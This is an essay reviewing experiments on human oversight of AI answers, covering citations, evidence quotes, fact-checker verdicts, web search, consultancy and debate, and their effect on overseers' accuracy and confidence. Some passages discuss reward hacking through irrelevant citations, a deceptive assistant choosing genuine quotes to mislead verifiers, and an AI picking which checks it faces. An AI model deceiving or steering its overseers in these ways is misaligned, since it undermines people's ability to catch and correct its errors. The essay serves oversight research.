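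If voters favour answers with irrelevant citations, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with citations of any kind. This can happen even if the citations did not cause people's votes, because the reward model can learn any pattern that predicts those votes. The language model can then raise its score by adding links, and irrelevant links are easier to find than supporting ones.

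The Search Arena coefficients suggest that the incentive to find good citations might be weak. Between equally strong systems, a one-unit advantage in irrelevant citations gives an answer a 56.8% chance of winning, and a one-unit advantage in supporting citations gives it 57.1%. A model trained on these votes would be rewarded almost as much for irrelevant citations as for supporting ones. The SciArena votes would be better for training, because unsupported citations lowered an answer's chances of winning.

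Neither Miroyan and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues trained a model on the votes to see whether this happens, so it remains a prediction. Developers could test it by training one model on ordinary votes and another on votes from people who had checked the citations, then comparing how many irrelevant links each added.

Replacing the voters with model judges might not solve the problem. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Hou and colleagues suggest giving human voters clear criteria for citations, as well as tools that show the key passage from each source. They also suggest giving model judges access to the documents.

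### When sources help readers

Higher trust in cited answers would be harmless, or even useful, if sources also helped people reject wrong answers. Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched people think aloud while using an AI system, to learn which features of an answer affected how much people relied on it. They then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from AI answers, some of them wrong.

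Explanations made participants rely more on the AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources and self-contradictory explanations both reduced reliance on wrong answers. The contradictions gave readers a visible sign that something was wrong.

This result is compatible with those of Ding and colleagues and of Li and Aral, whose participants rated trust. Neither study compared ratings for right and wrong answers, so sources could raise average trust while still helping some readers catch errors. Kim and colleagues also used questions with definite answers, which a reader can often settle by opening one page, whereas many of Li and Aral's queries concerned disputed policy questions that no single page could settle, such as the effect of gun control on crime. Participants in the Ding study and the Li and Aral study also had no reward for being right and little reason to check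 the sources.

Another approach is to mark the claims that need checking. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti, David Rothschild and colleagues had people research and compare products with either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. People using the AI tool finished faster, and their decisions were about as accurate when its information was reliable, but they often relied on its mistakes. Colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information made them much more likely to notice the errors and improved their decisions.

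Li and Aral tested similar highlighting and found that it lowered trust by 0.16 points, a larger change than the increase from references. Marking only the doubtful claims lowered trust further than marking both doubtful and well-supported ones. They present the drop as a possible obstacle to trust in AI search. But they had found conflicting evidence on the claims marked as doubtful, so readers may have been right to become more doubtful. A company that judged the feature by trust ratings might remove it even if it helped users catch mistakes.

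## Fact-checkers assisted by AI evidence

A citation is little use to readers who don't open the source. An AI assistant can show them the relevant quotes and withhold its own verdict so that they have to reach one themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this approach at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, and varied how much of an AI fact-checker's work the people saw.

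### How the AI checked a sentence

The sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each one accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned on fact-checks that people had written. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
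2. Search the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotes.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, referring to the quotes.
5. Rate each claim and then the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

A program checked the output's format, and every quote was copied word for word from a search result. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict, and it matched accuracy fairly well.

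### Dividing the sentences between people and AI

The AI's verdict was right on 87.7% of the sentences. In the first round, 475 people recruited online did the same task without the AI's help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences (84.7% according to the paper's appendix).

People did better than the AI where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave overall accuracy of 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

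Under this division of work, people never had the chance to correct the AI's errors on sentences where its confidence was above the cutoff. The published percentages imply that there were about 125 such errors, out of about 236 in total.

### From search results to verdicts

In the second round, ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated sentences on which the AI had low confidence. One group had no help, and the other nine each saw a different selection of the AI's output. One of the nine saw two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts. All nine could also do their own research online and saw an on-screen warning that the AI's information might be misleading.

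The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. The figures marked "about" are estimates from the paper's regression results, and "no clear change" means no significant difference from the group without help.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
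| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone, or quotes and reasoning without a verdict | No clear change | About 78% or more | About 53–57% |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | About 78% or more | About 53% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score | No clear change | 84% | About 46% |
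| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The quotes helped when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as accuracy falling below the unassisted level when the AI is wrong. By that definition, people who saw only search results and quotes did not over-rely on the AI.

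Adding a confidence score to the full fact-check made little difference. This is surprising because the AI's confidence was low for all these sentences, so a reader who took the score seriously would have had good reason to doubt the verdict.

Showing the AI's verdict with a confidence score significantly lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without a verdict, did not lower it significantly, but some of the estimated falls were almost as large, at 8 to 9 points. The AI's reasoning may therefore mislead people even when its verdict is hidden.

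Quotes could be useful even when the AI was wrong, because it might have found good evidence and then misread it. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, and pointed out that this does not show whether the evidence was misleading.

The evidence that quotes improve overall accuracy is weaker than the evidence that full fact-checks mislead people. Quotes were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But if none of the nine forms tested had any effect, up to one study in five would still produce a result at least that strong. People who saw quotes were also not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw the full fact-check.

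In a further test, people could earn double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Those who saw quotes were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, not a significant difference. The bonus did not prevent over-reliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong, people without help were right 67% of the time, compared with about 40% for those who saw its quotes, reasoning and verdicts.

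### What changed with practice

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotes with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these votes for the uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using votes from people without help. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were on sentences where the AI was confident but wrong, so giving people better help could not have prevented them.

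The quotes may not account for all of the 2-point gain. The people who saw them could have taken part in earlier rounds, while the unassisted votes came from the first round, when everyone was newer to the task.

A third round showed how much experience might matter. People without help now got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 uncertain ones, up from 67.3% in the second round. Practice is the likeliest explanation, though the people who kept coming back may also have been better at the task to begin with. The combined system's accuracy in this round was:

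| Help given to people on uncertain sentences | Accuracy of combined system |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 90.5% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score | 88.9% |

All four combinations still beat the AI alone, but the quotes no longer helped significantly. The full fact-check with a confidence score now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The AI was still right on only about 60% of those sentences, so following it did more harm once people's own judgment had improved. An organisation that tested an assistant on new staff could therefore misjudge its value to experienced staff.

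### Passages, explanations and confidence

Jain and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a four-point scale but did not analyse the ratings, so their experiments cannot show whether quotes made people overconfident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, did analyse confidence.

Its 80 participants each judged 20 claims that people had written to be hard to verify, such as one about how many spacecraft have visited Neptune and how many moons it has. Half the claims were true. Each participant was in one of five groups. Some saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. The verdicts in these explanations were correct 78% of the time.

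| What people saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not given |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | Not given |

As in the DeepMind experiments, people who saw the AI's conclusion did best when it was right and worst when it was wrong. Adding the passages to the explanation did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong conclusions, even though people spent almost three times as long on each claim. Overall, people were about equally accurate with passages (73%) and explanations (74%), compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim.

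Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, which Si and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw passages averaged more than 0.6 when their judgments were wrong. Those who saw only an explanation were less confident, whether they were right or wrong. Compared with explanations, passages led to less over-reliance but more confidence, and overall accuracy was about the same.

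The figure of 0.6 does not prove overconfidence, because these ratings are not probabilities and even a well-calibrated person will be fairly confident in some wrong answers. The difference between the groups is more informative, because their accuracy was similar. But each group had only 16 people, and Si and colleagues do not report a significance test for the difference in confidence.

The study did not test why passages made people more confident. Participants may have felt surer because they spent longer on each claim, or because they read the source themselves. The amount of text may also have mattered, as it seemed to for the horse-race handicappers.

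### How over-reliance and overconfidence can come apart

Evidence could reduce over-reliance and still increase overconfidence, as in the following example of 100 sentences on which the AI is wrong. The accuracy figures are close to those in the DeepMind experiment, but the confidence figures are invented.

| | Full fact-check | Quotes only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings | 45 | 64 |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 85% |
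| Overconfidence gap | 15 points | 21 points |

With quotes alone, people make 19 fewer errors but are more overconfident. That is clearly an improvement if their ratings are final, but more errors could go uncorrected if a second person re-checks only the ratings the first person was unsure about.

People can also follow an AI without trusting it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which people judged whether an AI trading agent had deceived its manager about an insider tip. The correct answer was no. Three people without help all answered correctly, two with 75% confidence and one with 50%. Three others, who saw possible answers with reasons for each, all wrongly chose yes, with confidence of only 50%, 25% and 50%. All three over-relied on the AI, but their low confidence would at least have given an overseer a reason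 to check again.

### Later experiments

No study of other kinds of oversight has yet repeated the comparison between quotes alone and fuller fact-checks, but three studies from 2026 test related forms of help.

Warren and colleagues let all participants open the documents behind an AI's verdicts and found that people accepted 36% of its wrong verdicts. People who also read an explanation of the verdict accepted 39%, and those who saw no explanation accepted 36%, which was not a significant difference. But 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict, so the explanation seems to have replaced some reading. Because everyone had access to the documents, the study cannot show how much that access reduced over-reliance.

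*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) combined people's answers with GPT-5-mini's on 1,886 questions, ranging from facts and science to detecting deception. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. One reason was that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence also did little to indicate which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it identified the AI's errors no better than chance.

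On questions where the AI was unsure, some people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the help did not clearly make them better at correcting the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it does not meet the DeepMind study's definition, because accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong.

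Shi and colleagues did find a fall. They collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many about unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. One form of help showed people up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, with a reason for each. The other used Gemini 3 Flash to split the question into smaller ones and answer most of them. The table shows how often a majority of three people was right when the model's own answer was wrong.

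| Help | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini 3 Flash | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Most of this harm does not show up in overall accuracy, because people who had help agreed with the model more often when it was right. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the possible answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

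People who received the smaller questions also reported higher confidence. The researchers combined people with the AI by using whichever answer had the higher calibrated confidence. This combined system chose these people's answers more often than those of people without help, but it was no more accurate. Its estimated accuracy was 0.5 points lower, which was within the margin of error. Inflated confidence can therefore lead an oversight system to give some answers more weight than their accuracy justifies.

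The researchers could not establish that they had assigned people to the groups at random, so the comparisons cannot be treated as a randomized experiment. The assistants worked without web search, which may explain why the list of possible answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Shi and colleagues call evidence without a verdict a promising approach, but they did not test it.

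### Quotes chosen to mislead

The DeepMind experiments tested an assistant that made honest mistakes. Its developers had trained it to look for evidence on both sides, and people saw its search results as well as the quotes it selected. A deceptive assistant could select only quotes that seemed to support a false sentence. A program that checked the quotes word for word would not catch this, because each quote could be genuine.

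The results include a mild test of slanted evidence. The quotes people saw came from a run that had reached the AI's chosen verdict, even when the screen did not show that verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw these quotes were still right 64.0% of the time, no worse than people without help. But the AI had selected the quotes to find the answer, not to persuade anyone, and it may often have included a quote that showed the verdict was wrong.

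Deliberate selection would remove that protection. The quotes would then be weak evidence, like any one-sided case, and hiding the verdict wouldn't help because every quote would point towards it. Readers might not notice that anything was missing, just as people who read only one side in the school merger experiment did not. Some participants in Warren and colleagues' study found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although they did not know where the statistics came from, and a misleading assistant could exploit this too.

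A direct test would give three groups the same sentences with different quotes: the most informative ones, those that best support "accurate", or those that best support "inaccurate". Nobody would see a verdict, and everyone would state the probability that each sentence was accurate. Half of each group would also see the full search results, to test whether people notice what the assistant left out. If slanted quotes made people wrong more often but no less confident, showing evidence without a verdict would protect them from an AI's unintentional mistakes but not from deliberate deception.

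## Overseers who research an AI's answer or hear arguments about it

Overseers can question an AI, search the web, or have another system argue the opposite case, rather than rely on evidence the AI has chosen for them. Each of these could expose a mistake, but it also supplies more material that might make a wrong answer look right.

### Questioning a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people who judged a model's answers on subjects they knew little about. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, which is roughly what the overseer of a capable AI system would expect.

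In the first experiment, 192 people each answered one question on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options. Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then gave new probabilities. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the chat. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on a question and could not consult anything else. GPT-3.5's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

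| | Accuracy after the chat | Change in the odds people gave the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 69% | About 5 times higher |
| Arguments for both options, then chat | 73% | About 3 times higher |
| Model alone | 75% | |

The chat improved people's accuracy, which had been 55% beforehand, but they would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's direct answer. The overall difference between the two groups was not significant.

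Reading both arguments did make participants significantly more accurate on questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and it uses only one question per person.

The arguments also made people less sure of the model's answer, and this worsened their Brier scores, from 0.329 to 0.376. Both groups were about equally accurate overall, and the model was right three-quarters of the time, so the people who trusted it more scored better. (These scores are too high for the usual formula at this level of accuracy. They probably add up the errors for both options, so they can't be compared with Brier scores from other studies.)

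Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

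### Twenty minutes of online research

The second experiment gave overseers much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 questions on similar subjects and earned at least $840. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

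After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in a second wave of the experiment, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues show the rise in graphs but do not state its size. Participants moved further towards GPT-4's correct answers than towards its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart.

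All this work did not make people more accurate than the model. They got 74% of the questions right without the list and 73% with it, and would have got 75% right by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing GPT-4's answer may have brought people's accuracy closer to the model's own, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best.

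The list of suggested questions did not help either. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. People with the list moved less towards GPT-4's answer than people without the list when the answer was right, and just as far when it was wrong.

### Why research can strengthen a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits an existing belief. Participants expected GPT-4 to be right. They may have become more confident each time they found support for any of its claims, much as Oskamp's judges seemed to fit later facts to an early impression.

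One Lojban question, for example, asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I" and differed only in the word for crying. GPT-4 suggested checking, among other things, whether those opening words were correct. Anyone who confirmed this would have learned that GPT-4 was right about something, but not which translation was better, since both used those words.

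Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a person's research finds the right answer 73% of the time, as it did for the ten people without GPT-4's answers. Suppose also that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the person reaches the same answer as an AI that is right 75% of the time, Bayes' theorem gives a confidence of 89%. If the person reaches a different answer, confidence in the AI's answer should fall to about 53%.

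When the AI is wrong, such research would contradict its answer 73% of the time. Average confidence in the AI's wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 62%. In practice, people who search for the answer may get the same questions wrong as the AI, so the fall should be smaller. But if people start out well calibrated and weigh the evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should not rise.

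The measurements before and after research covered the same wrong answers from GPT-4, so a change in which errors remained can't explain the increase.

Other explanations remain possible. Participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little when they first read its answers and then corrected this. In the first wave, people who finished early were also told to spend the rest of their time verifying GPT-4's claims, which could have encouraged them to look for confirmation. The second wave dropped this instruction, but confidence in wrong answers still rose.

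The experiment also can't separate the effect of knowing the AI's answer from the effect of searching. A better test would have everyone research the same questions but show half the participants the AI's answer only after they had finished. If confirmation bias is responsible, those participants should be less confident in the AI's wrong answers than the people who saw the answers first.

### An earlier success, re-examined

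Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with a model answered difficult factual and reading-comprehension questions more accurately than either people or the model did alone.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler possible explanation for the factual questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right.

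Participants may therefore have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This can make a person and a model more accurate together than either is alone, even if the person can't recognise a bad argument. The advantage would shrink as models learned more of what people know.

The number of messages is weak evidence for this, because people probably ask more about harder questions. Search agents also often search more when they end up wrong. There was no such pattern for reading comprehension, so people may have contributed something else there. But the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues fits their explanation. It used topics that participants knew little about, and the advantage of working with the model disappeared.

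### Searching the web without an AI

Long before chatbots existed, people could become surer of wrong answers by searching online. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* (Lau and Coiera, 2008) reports an experiment with 211 students at an Australian university. The students answered health questions, such as whether vitamin C helps prevent colds, before and after using a search engine that covered only vetted health sources. They rated their confidence on a four-point scale, and the table counts the top two ratings as confident.

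| | Before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61.2% | 82.0% |
| Confident, among correct answers | 61.6% | 95.5% |
| Confident, among wrong answers | 55.3% | 82.0% |
| Number of confident wrong answers | 199 | 137 |

After the search, a larger share of the wrong answers were confident, but there were fewer wrong answers overall. The number of confident wrong answers fell by almost a third, and a confident answer became more likely to be right. Someone who checked only the unconfident answers would still have missed 137 errors.

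The rise from 55.3% to 82.0% compares different sets of answers, 360 before the search and 167 after it. It may also be overstated, because the earlier set includes 147 cases in which students answered "don't know", whereas Lau and Coiera removed anyone who gave that answer after searching. Looking only at students who were wrong both times avoids part of this problem. Of these, 52% became more confident and 14% less confident, although the number of cases does not quite match the paper's other tables.

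Lau and Coiera cite an earlier study that found similar overconfidence among professionals. Among clinicians who did not know an answer before searching and were still wrong afterwards, 60% of doctors and 52% of specialist nurses were confident or very confident in their wrong answers.

When the students saw how earlier participants had answered, those who were already confident changed 6% of their answers, while the others changed 34%. The confident students were right more often, so they had less reason to change.

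The students could find only reliable pages, but the open web includes pages that repeat the falsehood someone is trying to check. In 2024, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it, which is a more direct harm than making them more confident in the errors that remain.

### Search results beside an AI's answer

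Search can also help people reject falsehoods. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, showed 560 Americans answers from three language models to everyday questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. Each person saw three accurate answers, three with a minor falsehood and three with a major one. A minor falsehood might be that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines, and a major one might be that it wraps around the organs and makes people laugh uncontrollably.

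One group saw only the answers. Another saw the top three Google results beside each answer, and a third ran its own Google searches. Participants rated each answer's accuracy and then their confidence in that judgment, both from 1 to 5.

| | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated accuracy, accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Rated accuracy, minor falsehoods | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
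| Rated accuracy, major falsehoods | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence, accurate answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence, minor falsehoods | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence, major falsehoods | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Both kinds of search results lowered belief in the false answers by similar amounts. Only people who searched for themselves also rated the accurate answers significantly higher. The two groups' search results were about equally relevant and equally likely to contain the right answer, so better results don't explain the difference. People may put more weight on support they find themselves than on support the AI supplies.

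People who ran their own searches were the most confident, and some of that confidence was justified because they also separated accurate answers from false ones most clearly. But even they gave minor falsehoods an average rating of 3.42, above the middle of the scale. The ratings are not probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether confidence rose too much.

These results differ from those of Recchia and colleagues, whose participants became surer of wrong answers after searching. The most likely reason is that the two experiments used different kinds of questions. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, about nine in ten searches returned the right answer. Recchia and colleagues had rewritten many of their questions so that searching for the exact wording wouldn't find the answers. Their participants had to combine partial evidence, which leaves more room to interpret it in favour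 of the AI.

### One adviser or two

Instead of searching, an overseer can listen to arguments. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for one answer, and the overseer can usually ask it questions. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Researchers often make the adviser in consultancy defend the wrong answer half the time, so that it has no built-in advantage.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who together completed 448 sessions of each format. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources, and the exchanges lasted three rounds.

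| Participants and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Everyone, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Mainstream, one adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Sceptics, one adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Sceptics, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |

People were 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant.

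Debate also limited confidence. Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by about 20 points after a session with one adviser and by about 10 after a debate. People were still overconfident in both formats, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after one adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so people who had heard one adviser would have scored better by reporting no opinion at all. (Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some may not have meant it as an exact probability.)

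Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, repeated the comparison with less contentious subjects. Each participant judged one pair of statements about a scientific or technological development. They chose between the two statements, heard from copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only supported research into them.

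| | One adviser (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Mean confidence | 57.4% → 73.4% | 58.2% → 67.9% |
| Overconfidence gap | 6 → 25 points | 17 → 10 points |

The gaps are approximate because the confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and didn't measure probability, but their direction is clear. A single adviser raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, while debate raised confidence by 10 points and accuracy by 16.

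The debate group also started 10 points less accurate, so it had more room to improve. After the arguments, its accuracy was only 9 points higher than the other group's, a difference that could easily be due to chance with this many people.

Debate may also help on related questions. Another 89 people read a debate and then judged a different statement on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, but the final figure was not significantly better than guessing.

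### How an opposing case restrains confidence

The number of people who changed their minds shows more clearly how debate worked. The published results of both studies imply the following rates.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected, Rahman and colleagues (mainstream participants) | 42% | 43% |
| Right answers abandoned, Rahman and colleagues (mainstream participants) | 36% | 13% |
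| Wrong answers corrected, Carro and colleagues | 41% | 35% |
| Right answers abandoned, Carro and colleagues | 44% | 11% |

Debate helped mainly because far fewer people abandoned correct answers than with a single adviser. It did not correct noticeably more wrong answers.

The supersonic flight example suggests why. The debater defending the false statement argued that nobody had built a reliable supersonic passenger aircraft, so there was nothing to ban. The opponent contradicted this by pointing out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Someone who heard only the first argument might have accepted it.

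An adviser who argues for the other side can also limit a listener's confidence without winning the argument. Griffin and Tversky's participants neglected the alternative, which is harder to do when someone is arguing for it. Hearing a plausible case for each side also shows the listener that a wrong answer can have a good argument behind it, so a good argument is weaker evidence than it seemed.

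The experiments probably exaggerate the danger of a single adviser in ordinary use. In both studies, the adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, where an AI argues for the answer it chooses, the AI is usually right more than half the time, so trusting it does less harm and may be justified. Recchia and colleagues used a version of open consultancy in both their experiments. In 2025, they knew of no published test with human judges and an advanced model as the adviser in which another method had done better.

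### When opposing arguments fail

Opposing arguments can lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, as they did in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Two equally polished arguments may make a question look evenly balanced even when the AI's record gives good reason to favour one answer. Telling people which answer the AI prefers would preserve that information but could bring back the bias that the opposing argument is meant to reduce.

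Debate also can only make judges more accurate if the correct side has better arguments and the judges can recognise them. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, two opposing fact-checks did not clearly improve accuracy. If both sides can argue equally well, judges should return to the level of confidence that was reasonable before the debate.

People may also become too confident after the debate ends. Carro and colleagues had some participants discuss a debate in small groups before giving a final answer. Among the 50 who began with a false belief about the general topic, accuracy was 48% both before and after the discussion, but average confidence rose from 63% to 68%.

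Even so, participants who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Accuracy was 61% among all participants who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion. It was 75% among those with confidence of 85 or more, still well below their stated confidence.

### Model judges

Language models had more trouble than people judging the same debates. When the models were given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop was not quite significant, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew many of the facts, so they had less to gain than people.

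Carro and colleagues also told some model judges to start from a true or false belief about the general topic. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

| Starting belief | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

Debate moved the model slightly further towards whatever it had been told to believe. A judge who hears both sides always hears arguments for the side it already favours, while a judge with one adviser sometimes hears only the other side. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved from 4% to 20% after debates that it entered with a false belief. These judges may simply have been following instructions, so the results are weak evidence about models that learned a false belief in training.

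Rahman and colleagues gave model judges the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people. After debate, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for model judges without such profiles.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In some runs, a critic then said whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

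Adding a critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion and did much less checking of its own than it did without a critic. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate.

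Elasky and colleagues scored the judges' verdicts but not their confidence. With only five combinations, the two conditions are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule.

### Counting checks instead of arguments

An overseer could also ignore how persuasive the arguments are and count only the checks that an answer passes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out mathematically when this is safe. Its example is an organiser checking an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts.

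Suppose the schedule has to meet ten requirements and breaks one of them. If the organiser picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly, the bad schedule will pass 90% of the time. It will pass 22 such checks in a row only about 10% of the time:

$$0.9^{22}\approx 0.10$$

A good schedule would pass every check, so 22 passes should multiply the organiser's odds that the schedule is good by about ten. If the AI chose the requirements instead, it could avoid the broken one, and no number of passes would be evidence that the schedule is good. Random selection removes the AI's control over which evidence the overseer sees. It also prevents overseers from checking only the parts they expect to be right, which confirmation bias might lead them to do.

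The method requires a claim that people can divide into checks, each with a known chance of exposing an error. A schedule meets these conditions, but a medical diagnosis or legal argument may not. People also make mistakes when they check, so each extra check is another chance for them to reject a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure, with mixed results, but only with language models in both roles, so nobody yet knows how well people would carry it out.
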